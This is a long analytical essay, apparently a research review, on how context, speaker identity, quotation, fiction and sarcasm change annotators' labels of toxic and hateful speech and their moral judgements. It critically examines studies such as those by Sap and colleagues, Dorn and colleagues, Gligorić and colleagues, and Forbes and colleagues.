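Context raises agreement when it clears up something that annotators had been interpreting differently. If half of them read a line as a threat and half as a joke, most will give the same label once the thread shows two friends joking. But agreement falls when context brings up an issue that nobody had considered. A remark about "that man" may look harmless to everyone until they learn that the man is a politician who has just been shot, and then they may disagree about whether it goes too far. In both cases the labels given with context rest on a better understanding of the remark, so a fall in kappa is not evidence against them.

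Agreement can also rise while labels get worse. "Take your country back my fellow citizens!" appeared in an aggressive thread, under a video from a right-wing populist channel about job losses in the pandemic. Without context, one of the YouTube annotators called it violent and the other called it acceptable. With context, both called it violent. The writer may have wanted violence, but alpha would rise just the same if the writer wanted people to vote and the annotators judged the comment by the thread and video around it.

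Suvarna and colleagues also found mixed results with invented conversations. They compared annotators who belonged to the group a statement was about with annotators who didn't. Adding context reduced disagreement between the two for statements about Asian and Black people, and increased it for the other six groups. The researchers treat the group members' labels as the standard, so they count a statement that only group members find toxic as harm that outsiders missed. On average, outsiders missed more harm when they had context. The context may have included details that group members recognised but that meant little to outsiders. If so, a project that removed the extra disagreement would lose information about the statements.

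*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of comments that annotators labelled in context, has an overall kappa of 0.42 for toxicity, so people can still disagree a good deal when they all have the context. Its creators sorted the disagreements by cause. Some were mistakes, some were between answers that were all correct, and some followed automatically from an earlier disagreement about the same comment. This is more useful than a single agreement score, because only the mistakes count against the labels. However, the creators relied on their own reading to sort the disagreements, and they covered only English comments on which annotators had agreed about the first four questions, probably including whether the comment was toxic at all.

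The best reason to prefer labels given with context is that, for some comments, context settles what the writer meant. Annotators who knew which room the bomb comment was about had relevant information, while the others had to guess. Where context leaves the meaning just as unclear, a changed label may be no better than the old one. The agreement scores don't distinguish between these cases, and Ljubešić and colleagues acknowledge that agreement falls well short of fully measuring quality. They still conclude that nobody should label hate speech outside its conversation, but a gain of 3.5 points doesn't justify such a strong conclusion.

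### Asking the people involved

Better evidence would come from the writer, who knows what they meant, and from the person they were addressing, who knows how it came across. Researchers have collected such evidence for bullying, emotions, and the difference between fact and opinion.

*You Don't Know How I Feel*, by Kim, Razi and colleagues, studied 2,000 posts from TalkLife, a peer-support platform used mostly by young people, where users choose a category for each post they write. Users had chosen "Bullying" for 1,200 of these posts. Five students then sorted the same posts, and their agreement (kappa) was initially 0.47. They met for two hours to discuss the 352 posts they couldn't agree on and wrote a set of rules, after which kappa rose to 0.79. They classified 535 posts as bullying in the end, so they must have rejected the users' choice for at least 665 of the 1,200.

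The students learned nothing new about the authors' lives in those two hours. Part of the gain in agreement came from a rule to label a post "not bullying" when unsure, which raises agreement whether or not the label is right. The authors' categories aren't a perfect standard either. An author may choose "Bullying" as the nearest fit on a long menu, even if the post describes no particular incident. Kim and colleagues also left out every post that contained the word "bully", which made the students' task harder. Still, the students' labels conflict with the authors' own on at least a third of the posts, despite a kappa of 0.79, which would normally be taken as a sign of good labels.

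Annotators have similar trouble with emotions. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared writers' own accounts of their feelings with labels from other people and from language models. Both sets of labels often failed to match the writers' accounts. Human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the writer.

People who take part in a conversation can misread it too. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (Chang, Cheng and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) surveyed 9,174 Facebook users about what they had intended with a comment, and 7,129 others about a comment they had replied to. Both groups also saw the post and the reply. Asked on a scale from 1 to 5 whether the comment was meant to express an opinion, commenters gave an average of 3.4 and repliers 3.8. The two groups rated different conversations, so the gap doesn't measure how often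 repliers misread a comment. It does suggest that context doesn't fully reveal what a writer intended, even to someone in the conversation.

Chang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the repliers' answers and tested them on the authors' intentions. These did about 3.4% worse, on average, than classifiers trained on the authors' own answers. Giving them the reply as well as the comment hardly changed how well they predicted the authors' intentions.

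None of these three studies compared labels with and without context to see which came closer to the author's account. The experiments on Wikipedia, news sites, Twitter, YouTube and Reddit compared the two conditions but had no account from the author to check the labels against. Researchers could do both by asking people, soon after an exchange, what they had meant and how they had taken the other person's words. They could then show one panel the comment alone and another panel the comment with its context, and see which panel's labels matched the answers more often.

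Researchers would first have to decide whether the writer's or the addressee's answer matters more. Jigsaw defines a comment as toxic if it is likely to make someone leave the discussion, so the addressee's reaction is the more direct test. For incitement to violence, the writer's intention matters more, but someone who meant a threat has good reason to say later that it was a joke. Asking both people would be a partial check on this, but it would be difficult to arrange. Chang and colleagues set out to study both sides of a conversation and got too few responses to pair writers with the people who had replied to them.

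## What changes when annotators know who is speaking?

Researchers can seldom ask writers what they meant, but can sometimes tell annotators who the writer is, or probably is. In African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday". Speakers of the dialect don't find it rude, but an annotator who doesn't know the dialect might. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that Perspective API gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

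### Tweets with a cue about the author

Sap and colleagues first examined two Twitter datasets that researchers often use to train hate speech classifiers. Tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in one dataset (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). These correlations don't prove that annotators misread the tweets, because the first dataset was collected by starting from terms in a hate speech database, and those terms may pick up different kinds of tweets in different dialects.

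Sap and colleagues gave the same 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers to test whether information about the author's dialect or race would change their judgements. One group (110 people) saw only the tweet. The second (143 people) also saw the dialect that software had detected, and the third (81 people) saw the tweet and the author's likely race, which the researchers had inferred from the dialect. Each tweet got five judgements per group. Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes". The table shows the results for tweets in African American English. The averages count "maybe" as half a "yes".

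| Cue | Offensive to anyone: "yes" | Offensive to anyone: average | Offensive to you: "yes" | Offensive to you: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 0.55 | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 0.44 | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 0.44 | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Both cues significantly lowered the ratings for "anyone", but only the race cue significantly affected whether workers were offended themselves. Each worker supplied dozens of ratings on average, so a few lenient workers could shift a group's results a little. But every group had more than 80 workers, so a few lenient ones are unlikely to explain a drop of 0.11.

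The groups differed in more than the cue, though. Workers in both cue groups also read a note explaining that certain terms, such as the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The race group also saw worked examples, which marked tweets by Black authors as not toxic and most of those by white authors as toxic. Workers could have concluded that the researchers wanted lower ratings for Black authors, whatever a particular tweet meant. To separate these influences, researchers could give some workers only the cue, some only the note, some both and some neither.

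### Correction or leniency?

Sap and colleagues also mention that workers, about three quarters of whom were white, may have lowered their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that cues like these can reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. In both cases, the label would change without the annotator understanding the tweet any better.

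A change in the average rating can't show whether a cue about the speaker corrected annotators' misreadings or just made them more lenient. Suppose annotators judge 100 tweets in African American English, of which 70 are friendly and 30 are real insults. Without the cue, they call 28 friendly tweets and 24 insults offensive, 52 in total. If the cue corrects misreadings, they might call only 14 friendly tweets offensive, but still 24 insults. If it just makes them more lenient, they might call 18 friendly tweets and 20 insults offensive. The total falls to 38 in both cases, but in the second, annotators miss four more insults than they did without the cue.

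A cue about the speaker could lower a tweet's ratings by changing how annotators interpret it or by making them more lenient. An experiment can distinguish the two by including tweets whose meaning doesn't depend on the cue, such as a plain threat in the same dialect. If ratings of those tweets fall too, annotators have become more lenient. Sap and colleagues had suitable tweets, because they sampled from every toxicity category and from different dialects. But they report a single average for all the tweets in African American English, so readers can't see whether the hateful ones kept their high ratings. They also don't report how the cues affected tweets in other dialects.

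Researchers could also ask annotators to paraphrase each tweet before rating it. If the cue corrected a misreading, the paraphrase should change along with the rating, but it might not if annotators only wanted to look unprejudiced. Hiding the purpose of the experiment would also help. PsyPost's *When reclaiming derogatory language goes wrong* describes an experiment in which 489 heterosexual Polish adults heard clips of people speaking in public, some of which contained an anti-gay slur. The participants thought they were evaluating audio software, so they had less reason to give the answers the researchers seemed to want.

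### The same words from different people

The speaker can change what a sentence implies. "Your English is very good" is a compliment when a language teacher says it to a student, but when a white man says it to a non-white colleague, it can imply that he expected worse. For *COBRA Frames*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 remarks from a website where people report everyday slights of this kind. For each remark, they prompted the language model GPT-3.5 to write one context (a speaker, a listener and a situation) that made it offensive and one that made it harmless. The model produced both contexts for 982 remarks, and three annotators rated each of these remarks in both.

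For their later tests, Zhou and colleagues kept the 344 combinations of remark and context on which all three annotators agreed. Half of these are offensive and half harmless, so they apparently consist of 172 remarks in two contexts each. If so, changing the context unanimously reversed the judgement for only about 18% of the remarks, although the model was instructed to write contexts that would reverse it. The annotators agreed fairly well (kappa was 0.73), so the contexts probably failed to reverse the judgement for most of the other remarks.

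The reversals can't all be attributed to the speaker, because the listener and the situation usually changed as well. "That's a good girl" is harmless when a parent is praising a daughter and offensive when a male boss says it to a female employee. Workplaces appeared in 28% of the contexts that made a remark more offensive and in 6% of those that made it less offensive. For families, the figures were 3% and 11%. To isolate the speaker's effect, researchers would have to keep the workplace and the employee the same and change only the speaker.

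Zhou and colleagues also built a larger collection of 32,582 combinations of statement and context, for which GPT-3.5 explained what the speaker intended, what the statement implied and how the listener might react. At least two of three annotators found 92% of a sample of 500 contexts plausible. In a sample of 567 combinations, a majority judged 97% of the explanations likely, and all three annotators did so for 84%. This is good evidence that the material is believable, but annotators may accept an explanation that they wouldn't have thought of themselves. The explanations also can't be checked against what the speakers meant, because the model invented the speakers.

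### Reclaimed slurs

A cue about the speaker can also change a label without changing what the words mean, because an annotator may think the words are acceptable only from some people. This is common with reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship.

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, chose 109 tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. Each tweet used a slur in a way that might not be derogatory, but a toxicity classifier had rated it as highly toxic. The researchers replaced the slur in each tweet with eight LGBTQ+ slurs in turn. Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two per text, judged whether each text was harmful, once supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur refers to (an insider) and once supposing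 that the author didn't (an outsider). The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful from an insider and 82.4% from an outsider.

This gap is far larger than any effect of earlier messages on toxicity labels, but the instructions created part of it. The definition of harm listed eleven kinds of harmful post, and nine of them, including attacking or stereotyping a minority, counted only if an outsider wrote the post. Annotators who followed the definition had to call an insider's post harmless unless it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system. The instructions did less to determine the figure for outsiders, because an outsider's post still had to fit one of the eleven kinds to count as harmful.

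Dorn and colleagues also had no condition in which annotators knew nothing about the author. For 464 of the texts, including one that ends with "some of us are actually really dumb", both annotators thought the wording showed that an insider was speaking. Annotators who were told nothing about the author would probably have assumed an insider wrote these texts anyway, and it's odd to suppose that an outsider wrote "us". The gap shows how much the speaker matters to these annotators, but not how many labels would be wrong if they didn't know who was speaking.

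The annotators evidently judged the text as well as the author's identity, since they didn't excuse every insider. Dorn and colleagues' classifier scores imply that only about 15 of the 464 texts counted as harmful when an insider wrote them. The other 100 or so harmful labels for insiders must have gone to the texts (fewer than 300) whose wording didn't make the author's membership clear. Insiders' posts were also more likely to count as harmful when they applied the slur to someone else.

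Annotators gave the same answer for 83% of texts when they assumed the speaker was an insider and 69.5% when they assumed the speaker was an outsider. Dorn and colleagues report a kappa of 0.80 for insiders, but ordinary kappa can't be that high when annotators choose from three answers and agree 83% of the time. The researchers probably used a version that gives partial credit when one annotator is unsure. They also dropped 88 texts that one annotator called harmful and the other harmless, so the published labels show less disagreement than there was between the annotators.

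Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found much less agreement within communities. Six LGBTQIA+ people judged 100 posts containing the f-word, six Black people judged 100 containing the n-word, and nine women judged 100 containing the b-word. The annotators said whether each use was derogatory. They also said whether they would want moderation software to report the post as hate speech if an insider had written it, and whether they would if an outsider had. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

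| Slur | Is it derogatory? | Report an insider? | Report an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| B-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The lowest alpha, −0.06, may be misleading. Both of the n-word annotators whom Chance and colleagues interviewed thought that only Black people should use the word. If the other four shared this view, they would have reported nearly every post by an outsider, and alpha can be close to zero when almost all the answers are the same. But the annotators did disagree about whether a slur was reclaimed, and were unanimous for only 11% to 13% of posts.

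Some of this disagreement came from missing context. One reader thought a tweet about women who want "a lemonade moment so bad" was about Beyoncé, who made an album called *Lemonade*, while another thought it was nonsense. But people also disagreed about who counts as an insider. One trans interviewee thought the f-word belonged to gay men who aren't trans, and that outsiders like themselves should avoid it. Telling annotators that an author is LGBTQIA+ would not settle whether that author may use the word.

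Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues asked people what they personally wanted and gave them no training. This probably explains much of the difference in agreement, although the posts and the agreement measures differed too. Neither study had enough annotators to show what a whole community thinks.

Annotators' labels may also depend less on which group they belong to than on whether they have their own experience in mind. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point scale of harm. Some first talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the topic. Their average rating was 3.12, compared with 2.78 for the others, and they agreed with each other less (alpha was 0.07 instead of 0.11). Recruiting people with a relevant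 background made no significant difference to the harm ratings. In a sample of written explanations, 13% relied on the literal wording alone after the conversation, compared with 41% without it. Annotators who lack context seem to draw on their own experience instead, especially if they have just been thinking about it, and people with different experiences interpret the posts differently. The conversation may also have hinted that the researchers wanted higher ratings. Munir and colleagues think the lower agreement counts against this, but agreement would also fall if only some people responded to the hint.

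### When nobody knows who the speaker is

Moderators often don't know who wrote a post, and annotators usually know even less. The cue about race in the Twitter experiment was a guess based on the dialect the researchers' software had detected. Sap and colleagues also ran the software on tweets by people who had stated their own race, and its score for African American English correlated at only 0.21 with being African American. Workers could tick a box if a guess seemed wrong, but they had only the tweet to check it against. A wrong cue could be worse than no cue, because annotators may trust it more than their own assumptions.

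Researchers who study reclaimed slurs can't always get information about the speaker. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026), in *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*, collected 4,983 posts containing LGBTQ+ terms, but had no author biographies for the 1,711 English posts. Annotators judged whether each post used its term in a reclaimed way, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The missing biographies may have lowered agreement in English, but they can't explain why agreement was so much higher in Italian than in Spanish, since both had biographies.

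In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) used a language model to guess from each Italian and Spanish tweet and its author's biography whether the author was affiliated with the LGBTQ+ community. It classed 430 of the Italian authors as affiliated, but only 207 of the Italian posts used a term in a reclaimed way, so at least 223 of the 430 (52%) did not. In Spanish the share was at least 63%. Adding these guesses to a classifier didn't improve its results, but the classifier already had the biographies, so this doesn't show that information about the author is useless.

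Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that inferring identity also poses risks to privacy and consent, and risks misclassifying people. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve moderation, because it supports surveillance. Authors can lie about themselves, too. If a platform excused slurs from anyone with a rainbow flag in their profile, people who wanted to insult others would have a reason to add one.

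Annotators who don't know who is speaking can give one label for an insider and another for an outsider, as they did in the studies by Dorn and colleagues and by Chance and colleagues. The speaker's identity matters only if the two labels differ. The project can then record that the answer depends on the speaker, which is more accurate than a single label based on a guess.

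## Do quotation, fiction and humour change the judgement?

Even when annotators know who wrote a text, they may not know whether the writer meant it. People repeat insults to complain about them, write dialogue for characters they despise, and jokingly say the opposite of what they think.

### Using words and mentioning them

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. In an example from *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it to talk about the word itself. Quoting someone is also a way of mentioning their words.

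Suppose annotators are judging the words "Get out of my shop, you", followed by an ethnic slur. A shopkeeper who shouts this at a customer uses the slur as an insult. If the customer later posts a complaint that quotes the shopkeeper, the complaint mentions the slur without using it as an insult. If a novelist gives the line to a villain, the villain uses the slur against another character, but the novelist hasn't insulted any real customer.

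An annotator who sees only the line can't tell whether a shopkeeper said it sincerely, someone quoted it in a complaint, or a villain says it in a novel. The rest of the sentence is probably enough to identify the complaint. For the novel, the annotator has to know that the passage is fiction and that a character is speaking, and may need several more pages to see whether the story invites readers to share the villain's contempt. The shopkeeper's sincerity is the hardest to confirm, because a short text can easily leave out the signs that someone is quoting or acting.

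### Software that mistakes a quotation for an attack

Counterspeech challenges someone else's hateful or false statement, and it often has to repeat part of it. Gligorić and colleagues tested whether software could recognise this. They paired hateful statements with rebuttals by human experts, such as "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". They also paired false claims about COVID-19 vaccines with rebuttals from social media users and recruited participants.

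When asked whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it, the language model GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the rebuttals to hate and 23.4% of the rebuttals to misinformation. When asked directly whether each text was hate speech or misinformation, it flagged 8.9% of the rebuttals to hate as hate speech and 10.2% of the rebuttals to misinformation as misinformation. Perspective's toxicity score did worse on hate, flagging 20.0% of the rebuttals while missing 37% of the real hate speech. The figures for rebuttals to hate come from only about 90 texts, so the true share that Perspective wrongly flags could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%.

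These rebuttals mostly contain their own context, because they state the claim they reject. A person who saw only the rebuttal about greed would understand it. Showing the software more of the conversation might not have prevented such errors, since it had failed to use the context already in the rebuttals.

Particular words probably triggered some of the errors. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the rebuttals that defended Jewish people and 0.8% of those that defended migrants. Gligorić and colleagues also report that rebuttals containing quotation marks were more likely to be flagged. For hate speech, their figures imply that GPT-4 flagged two of seven rebuttals with quotation marks and six of 83 without. If quotation marks made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 12% of the time. The evidence is stronger for misinformation, where GPT-4 flagged 25% of the rebuttals with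 quotation marks and 9.8% of the others.

The researchers then explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples, told it that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and asked it to reason step by step. It now flagged only 1.6% of the rebuttals to hate, and the share of real hate speech it caught fell only slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6%. GPT-4 seems to have become better at telling rebuttals from hate speech, because if it had just become more lenient, it should have missed much more of the hate speech.

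Gligorić and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same texts, so their experiment can't show how often human annotators make this mistake. Newer models may make the mistake less often than the ones they tested.

### Replies to hateful comments

Other counterspeech makes sense only next to the comment it answers. For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments and replies. Annotators labelled each reply as hate, counter-hate or neutral. One group of 375 saw the earlier comment first and had to wait a few seconds before they could reveal the reply. Another 299 people saw only the reply.

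"You're a sick person" looked like hate on its own, but annotators called it counter-hate when they saw that it was a reply to someone who had written "Go watch your incest porn on your own time." Context had the opposite effect on "Found the short guy!", which looked neutral until annotators saw that it was a reply to a man complaining about tall people and seats.

The table shows how the labels differed. The shares without the earlier comment follow from the paper's other figures.

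| Label | Share of replies without the earlier comment | Share of replies with it | Share of the labels given with context that were the same without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25% | 28% | 57% |
| Counter-hate | 12% | 23% | 26% |
| Neutral | 63% | 49% | 82% |

Yu and colleagues write that human judgements change "for most comments", but their figures imply that about 38% of the labels changed. Counter-hate was the only label that changed in most cases. They also reverse the direction of the largest change, writing that 55.1% of counter-hate replies became neutral once annotators saw the earlier comment. In their table, these replies were labelled neutral without the earlier comment and counter-hate with it.

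A flip rate of 38% is still far above the 5% in the Wikipedia and news experiments and the 13% on Twitter. It is higher partly because Yu and colleagues used three labels, which gives an item more ways to change. About 21% of the labels flipped when counting only whether a reply was labelled hate. Yu and colleagues also chose only pairs in which one of the comments contained a word from a list of hate terms, so their sample has many more borderline cases than ordinary conversation.

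Some of the flips are noise. The researchers discarded the least reliable annotators until Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.6, but about 30% of the pairs still fell short. With these label shares, an alpha of 0.6 means two annotators with the same information give different labels about a quarter of the time. The final labels are less noisy than individual ones because they combine several judgements.

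Noise can't easily explain why the share of counter-hate nearly doubled, though, since random label changes would go in both directions. The label's definition can explain the increase, because it makes the label depend heavily on context. A reply counts as counter-hate only if it opposes hate in another comment, and annotators who can't see that comment have to guess whether it was hateful.

### How much abuse needs the thread?

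*Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes the Contextual Abuse Dataset, for which trained annotators read whole Reddit threads and labelled about 25,000 posts and comments. For each abusive entry, they recorded whether they had needed earlier messages to reach the label. They needed them for roughly 25% to 32% of the abusive labels, depending on whether the abuse was about an identity, an affiliation (such as a political party) or an individual.

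In some of these entries, annotators needed the thread to know who "they" were. In others, a user was supporting someone else's abuse. In an example from Vidgen and colleagues, one person writes that they want to shoot members of some group, and another replies, "Go do it!" Annotators who see only the reply can't tell what it is encouraging.

Abusive labels made up about a fifth of the dataset, so the ones that needed context were about 5% or 6% of all labels. A project that labels comments without context might get most of its labels right and still miss over a quarter of the abuse.

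Annotators had already read the thread when they said whether they needed it, and a meaning can seem obvious once someone knows it. Vidgen and colleagues didn't have anyone label the entries without the thread, so they couldn't check these answers. The 25% to 32% also covers only abuse that context reveals, because annotators didn't record whether they needed context to call an entry neutral. The dataset therefore can't be used to count comments that look abusive but are harmless in context.

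All counterspeech needs context under the dataset's definition. Annotators could read the thread, but they still agreed poorly on the 220 counterspeech labels (kappa was 0.27, compared with 0.58 overall). Vidgen and colleagues attribute this partly to lack of practice with such a rare label and partly to the difficulty of judging whether a comment opposes abuse or quietly supports it.

### Does calling something fiction make it more acceptable?

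The most direct way to test whether fiction changes the judgement is to show people the same material and tell some of them that it's real and others that it's fiction. Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, using a 25-minute video of a real police interview in which Russell Williams, a Canadian air force officer, confesses to murder. They told one group that the video was real and the other that it was a drama with improvising actors, complete with a list of credits.

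The main analysis compares 44 people who were told the video was real with 42 who were told it was fiction and believed it. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Response to Williams | Told it was real | Told it was fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Moral approval | 3.53 | 3.60 |
| Disgust | 5.42 | 5.55 |
| Anger | 4.38 | 4.81 |
| Identification with him | 2.87 | 3.36 |

Only the difference in identification was statistically significant (p = 0.039). People who thought they were watching a drama identified with the murderer a little more, but didn't condemn him any less.

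Even the difference in identification is doubtful. Thompson and colleagues excluded another 37 people who had been told the video was fiction but suspected that it was real. They excluded nobody from the other group for a similar reason, so the groups may differ in how trusting or attentive their members were. With those 37 included, the gap shrinks from 0.49 to about 0.37 points and is no longer statistically significant (p ≈ 0.08).

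The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on moral approval. The data are compatible with the fiction label lowering approval by about 0.5 points or raising it by about 0.7.

Judging Williams is different from judging the video. A murder is wrong inside a story too, but viewers can condemn a character without objecting to the film. An annotator who reads the villain's slur may think the villain is vile and the novel is acceptable. Annotators need to know whether to judge the character or the text, or some will rate one and some the other.

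*Imagining wrong* (Sabo and Giner-Sorolla, 2017) is sometimes relevant but doesn't fill the gap. Participants judged someone who did something wrong in real life, imagined it, watched it in a film or did it in a video game. In one example, Janice puts false information on her CV and gets a job ahead of better-qualified candidates, or only imagines doing so. Across five experiments, participants were much more forgiving of harmful acts when they were fictional than when they were real. This difference was smaller or absent for acts that broke a taboo about sex or the body without hurting anyone. In the third experiment, condemnation of the taboo acts was only slightly lower when they were fictional, at 3.5 rather than 4.0 on a seven-point scale.

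Sabo and Giner-Sorolla traced much of this difference to beliefs about character. Participants thought that enjoying a fictional taboo act revealed bad character or would corrupt the person. But participants were judging different behaviour in each condition, since someone who imagines lying on a CV hasn't lied. The experiments therefore don't show whether annotators judge the same passage differently when they read it as fiction rather than as sincere.

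These two experiments offer little evidence for deciding how to label fiction, and neither involved writing by AI systems. To test whether a fictional frame changes how people judge such writing, researchers could show one panel a threatening monologue as an AI system's direct reply to a user, and show another panel the same monologue as a scene from a story the user had asked for. Both panels could then be asked whether the speaker is doing something wrong and, separately, whether the system should have written the monologue.

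### Sarcasm and jokes

There is better evidence for sarcasm that context changes what readers think a writer meant. In *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014) asked three students to judge whether Reddit comments were ironic. After giving a provisional answer, the students could ask to see the thread, the page it linked to and the author's earlier comments. On average, they asked for context on 30% of the 3,020 comments, with individual rates ranging from 12% to 56%.

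After seeing the context, the students changed about a quarter of their provisional answers. They switched from "ironic" to "not ironic" 383 times and the other way 106 times. The same student answered before and after, but the students had asked for help with these comments, so they were probably less sure about them than about the rest. They may also have been confident but wrong about some comments they didn't ask for help with.

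All three students decided that the comment "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" was ironic. The commenter had repeatedly mocked the US senator Ted Cruz in earlier comments. If the students had been able to see only that the comment appeared in a forum for conservatives, the context might have made them more confident in the wrong answer, because Cruz is a conservative and the praise would have seemed sincere.

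Annotators can find sarcasm hard to recognise even when they can read the whole thread. Vidgen and colleagues found that "orange man bad", which looks like an attack on Donald Trump, was used to mock Trump's opponents. They say such cases became clear only after several reviews and group discussion.

Wallace and colleagues asked whether a comment was ironic, not whether it was acceptable. A comment can be both a joke and racist. *Race and Ethnicity in Facebook Images and Text* notes that people often use sarcasm to mask racist ideology, but also to promote antiracism. So telling annotators that a line is a joke doesn't tell them whom the joke is against. To isolate the effect of joking, researchers would need to present the same line as sincere and as a joke, with the same speaker and target, and ask annotators how acceptable it is.

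### A quotation on Facebook

Facebook's rules determine which context its moderators may use. In October 2020, a user in the United States posted a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. According to the quotation, arguments should appeal to emotions and instincts, and truth matters less than tactics. The user added no comment, and Facebook removed the post.

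The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions. The Board's *Nazi quote* (2021) explains that Facebook treated any quotation from someone on its list of dangerous individuals as support for that person, unless the user made a different purpose explicit. Moderators could see that the post quoted Goebbels, named him and did not condemn him. They did not consider the comments, where the user's friends had understood the post as a comparison between Trump's presidency and the Nazi regime. The user confirmed this purpose to the Board.

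The Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the post. It considered the friends' comments relevant, along with the content of the quotation, the user's location and the timing during an election campaign. Facebook had all of this context and left it out of the decision only because its rules excluded it. The Board accepted that a company moderating on Facebook's scale may need to remove posts about dangerous organisations when it has too little context. A moderator may also have to decide before any friends have commented.

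Meta's *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) describes four more posts quoting Goebbels that Meta, Facebook's owner, initially removed. The posts included neutral, informative descriptions of Nazi propaganda that made their purpose clear. As with the rebuttals that GPT-4 misread, the moderation process made the wrong decision even though the context was available. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024), the Board's recommendations included checking how accurately reviewers applied the policy's exceptions.

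### Harm that remains

Recognising a quotation, story or joke doesn't settle whether the text is acceptable. A slur quoted in a complaint can still upset a reader from the group it insults. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether it's acceptable even to mention some slurs, especially when the writer could easily have avoided the word. They also warn that people can use mention to hide what they really mean and counterspeech to harass opponents. "You're a sick person" may oppose a hateful comment, but it's also an insult, and annotators using Yu and colleagues' three labels have to choose between the two.

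Fiction changes the judgement most when the harm depends on what the speaker means. A villain's threat to a hero frightens nobody in real life, because no real person is making it. But if a character in a thriller explains how to make a poisonous gas, with the correct ingredients and quantities, a reader could follow those instructions as easily as if they came from a manual. Annotators often can't check whether the user wanted the passage for a novel, and even if they could be certain, they would still have to judge what other readers could do with it.

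## How much can one added detail change a moral judgement?

People who judge everyday acts also depend on details, but some well-known moral datasets gave them very few. For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 62,000 were titles of posts from two Reddit forums, one where people confess things and one where they ask whether they behaved badly. The rest were headlines from the advice column Dear Abby and single sentences from short stories.

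One title reads "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend". A worker who sees only the title can't tell whether the girlfriend has a cold or cancer, or whether she wants company. Some of the story sentences give even less context, such as "They weren't sure either so he started asking friends."

### Moral judgements from one sentence

The workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb that the situations brought to mind. Each rule had to combine a judgement with an action, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", and had to make sense to someone who hadn't seen the situation. A rule could include a little context. In one model answer, for example, a family may cut off contact with a relative who has committed serious crimes. But the instructions warned workers against being too specific.

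Workers could write up to five rules for each situation. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", Forbes and colleagues list the rules that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge, but neither rule settles whether the theft excuses the punch.

*Scruples* (2020), by Nicholas Lourie, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi, kept the full text of 32,766 anecdotes by people who wanted to know whether they had broken a norm, along with 626,714 verdicts from forum members. The anecdotes average about 410 tokens (words or parts of words). Forbes and colleagues took their 30,000 "did I behave badly?" titles from the same collection but left out the stories and verdicts.

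Researchers could therefore use these posts to measure how much a full story changes a moral judgement. They would have to collect new verdicts both with and without the story, because a worker who writes a general rule and a forum member who votes on a person's conduct are answering different questions.

The best-known system trained on such material is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI presented in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a verdict such as "it's rude". *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) reports that Delphi's training data combined 1.7 million judgements from five datasets, including the two above.

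### Judgements that a new fact can overturn

A judgement is *defeasible* if it is reasonable on the facts given but a new fact can overturn it. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table. It is reasonable to infer that they are having a work meeting, until we learn that they are toddlers. In deductive logic, no new fact can overturn a conclusion while its premises hold. If all dogs bark and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks, whatever else we learn about him.

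Someone who withdraws a defeasible judgement hasn't necessarily made a mistake. An annotator who labels an act "wrong" without context and "fine" with it may have reasoned well both times.

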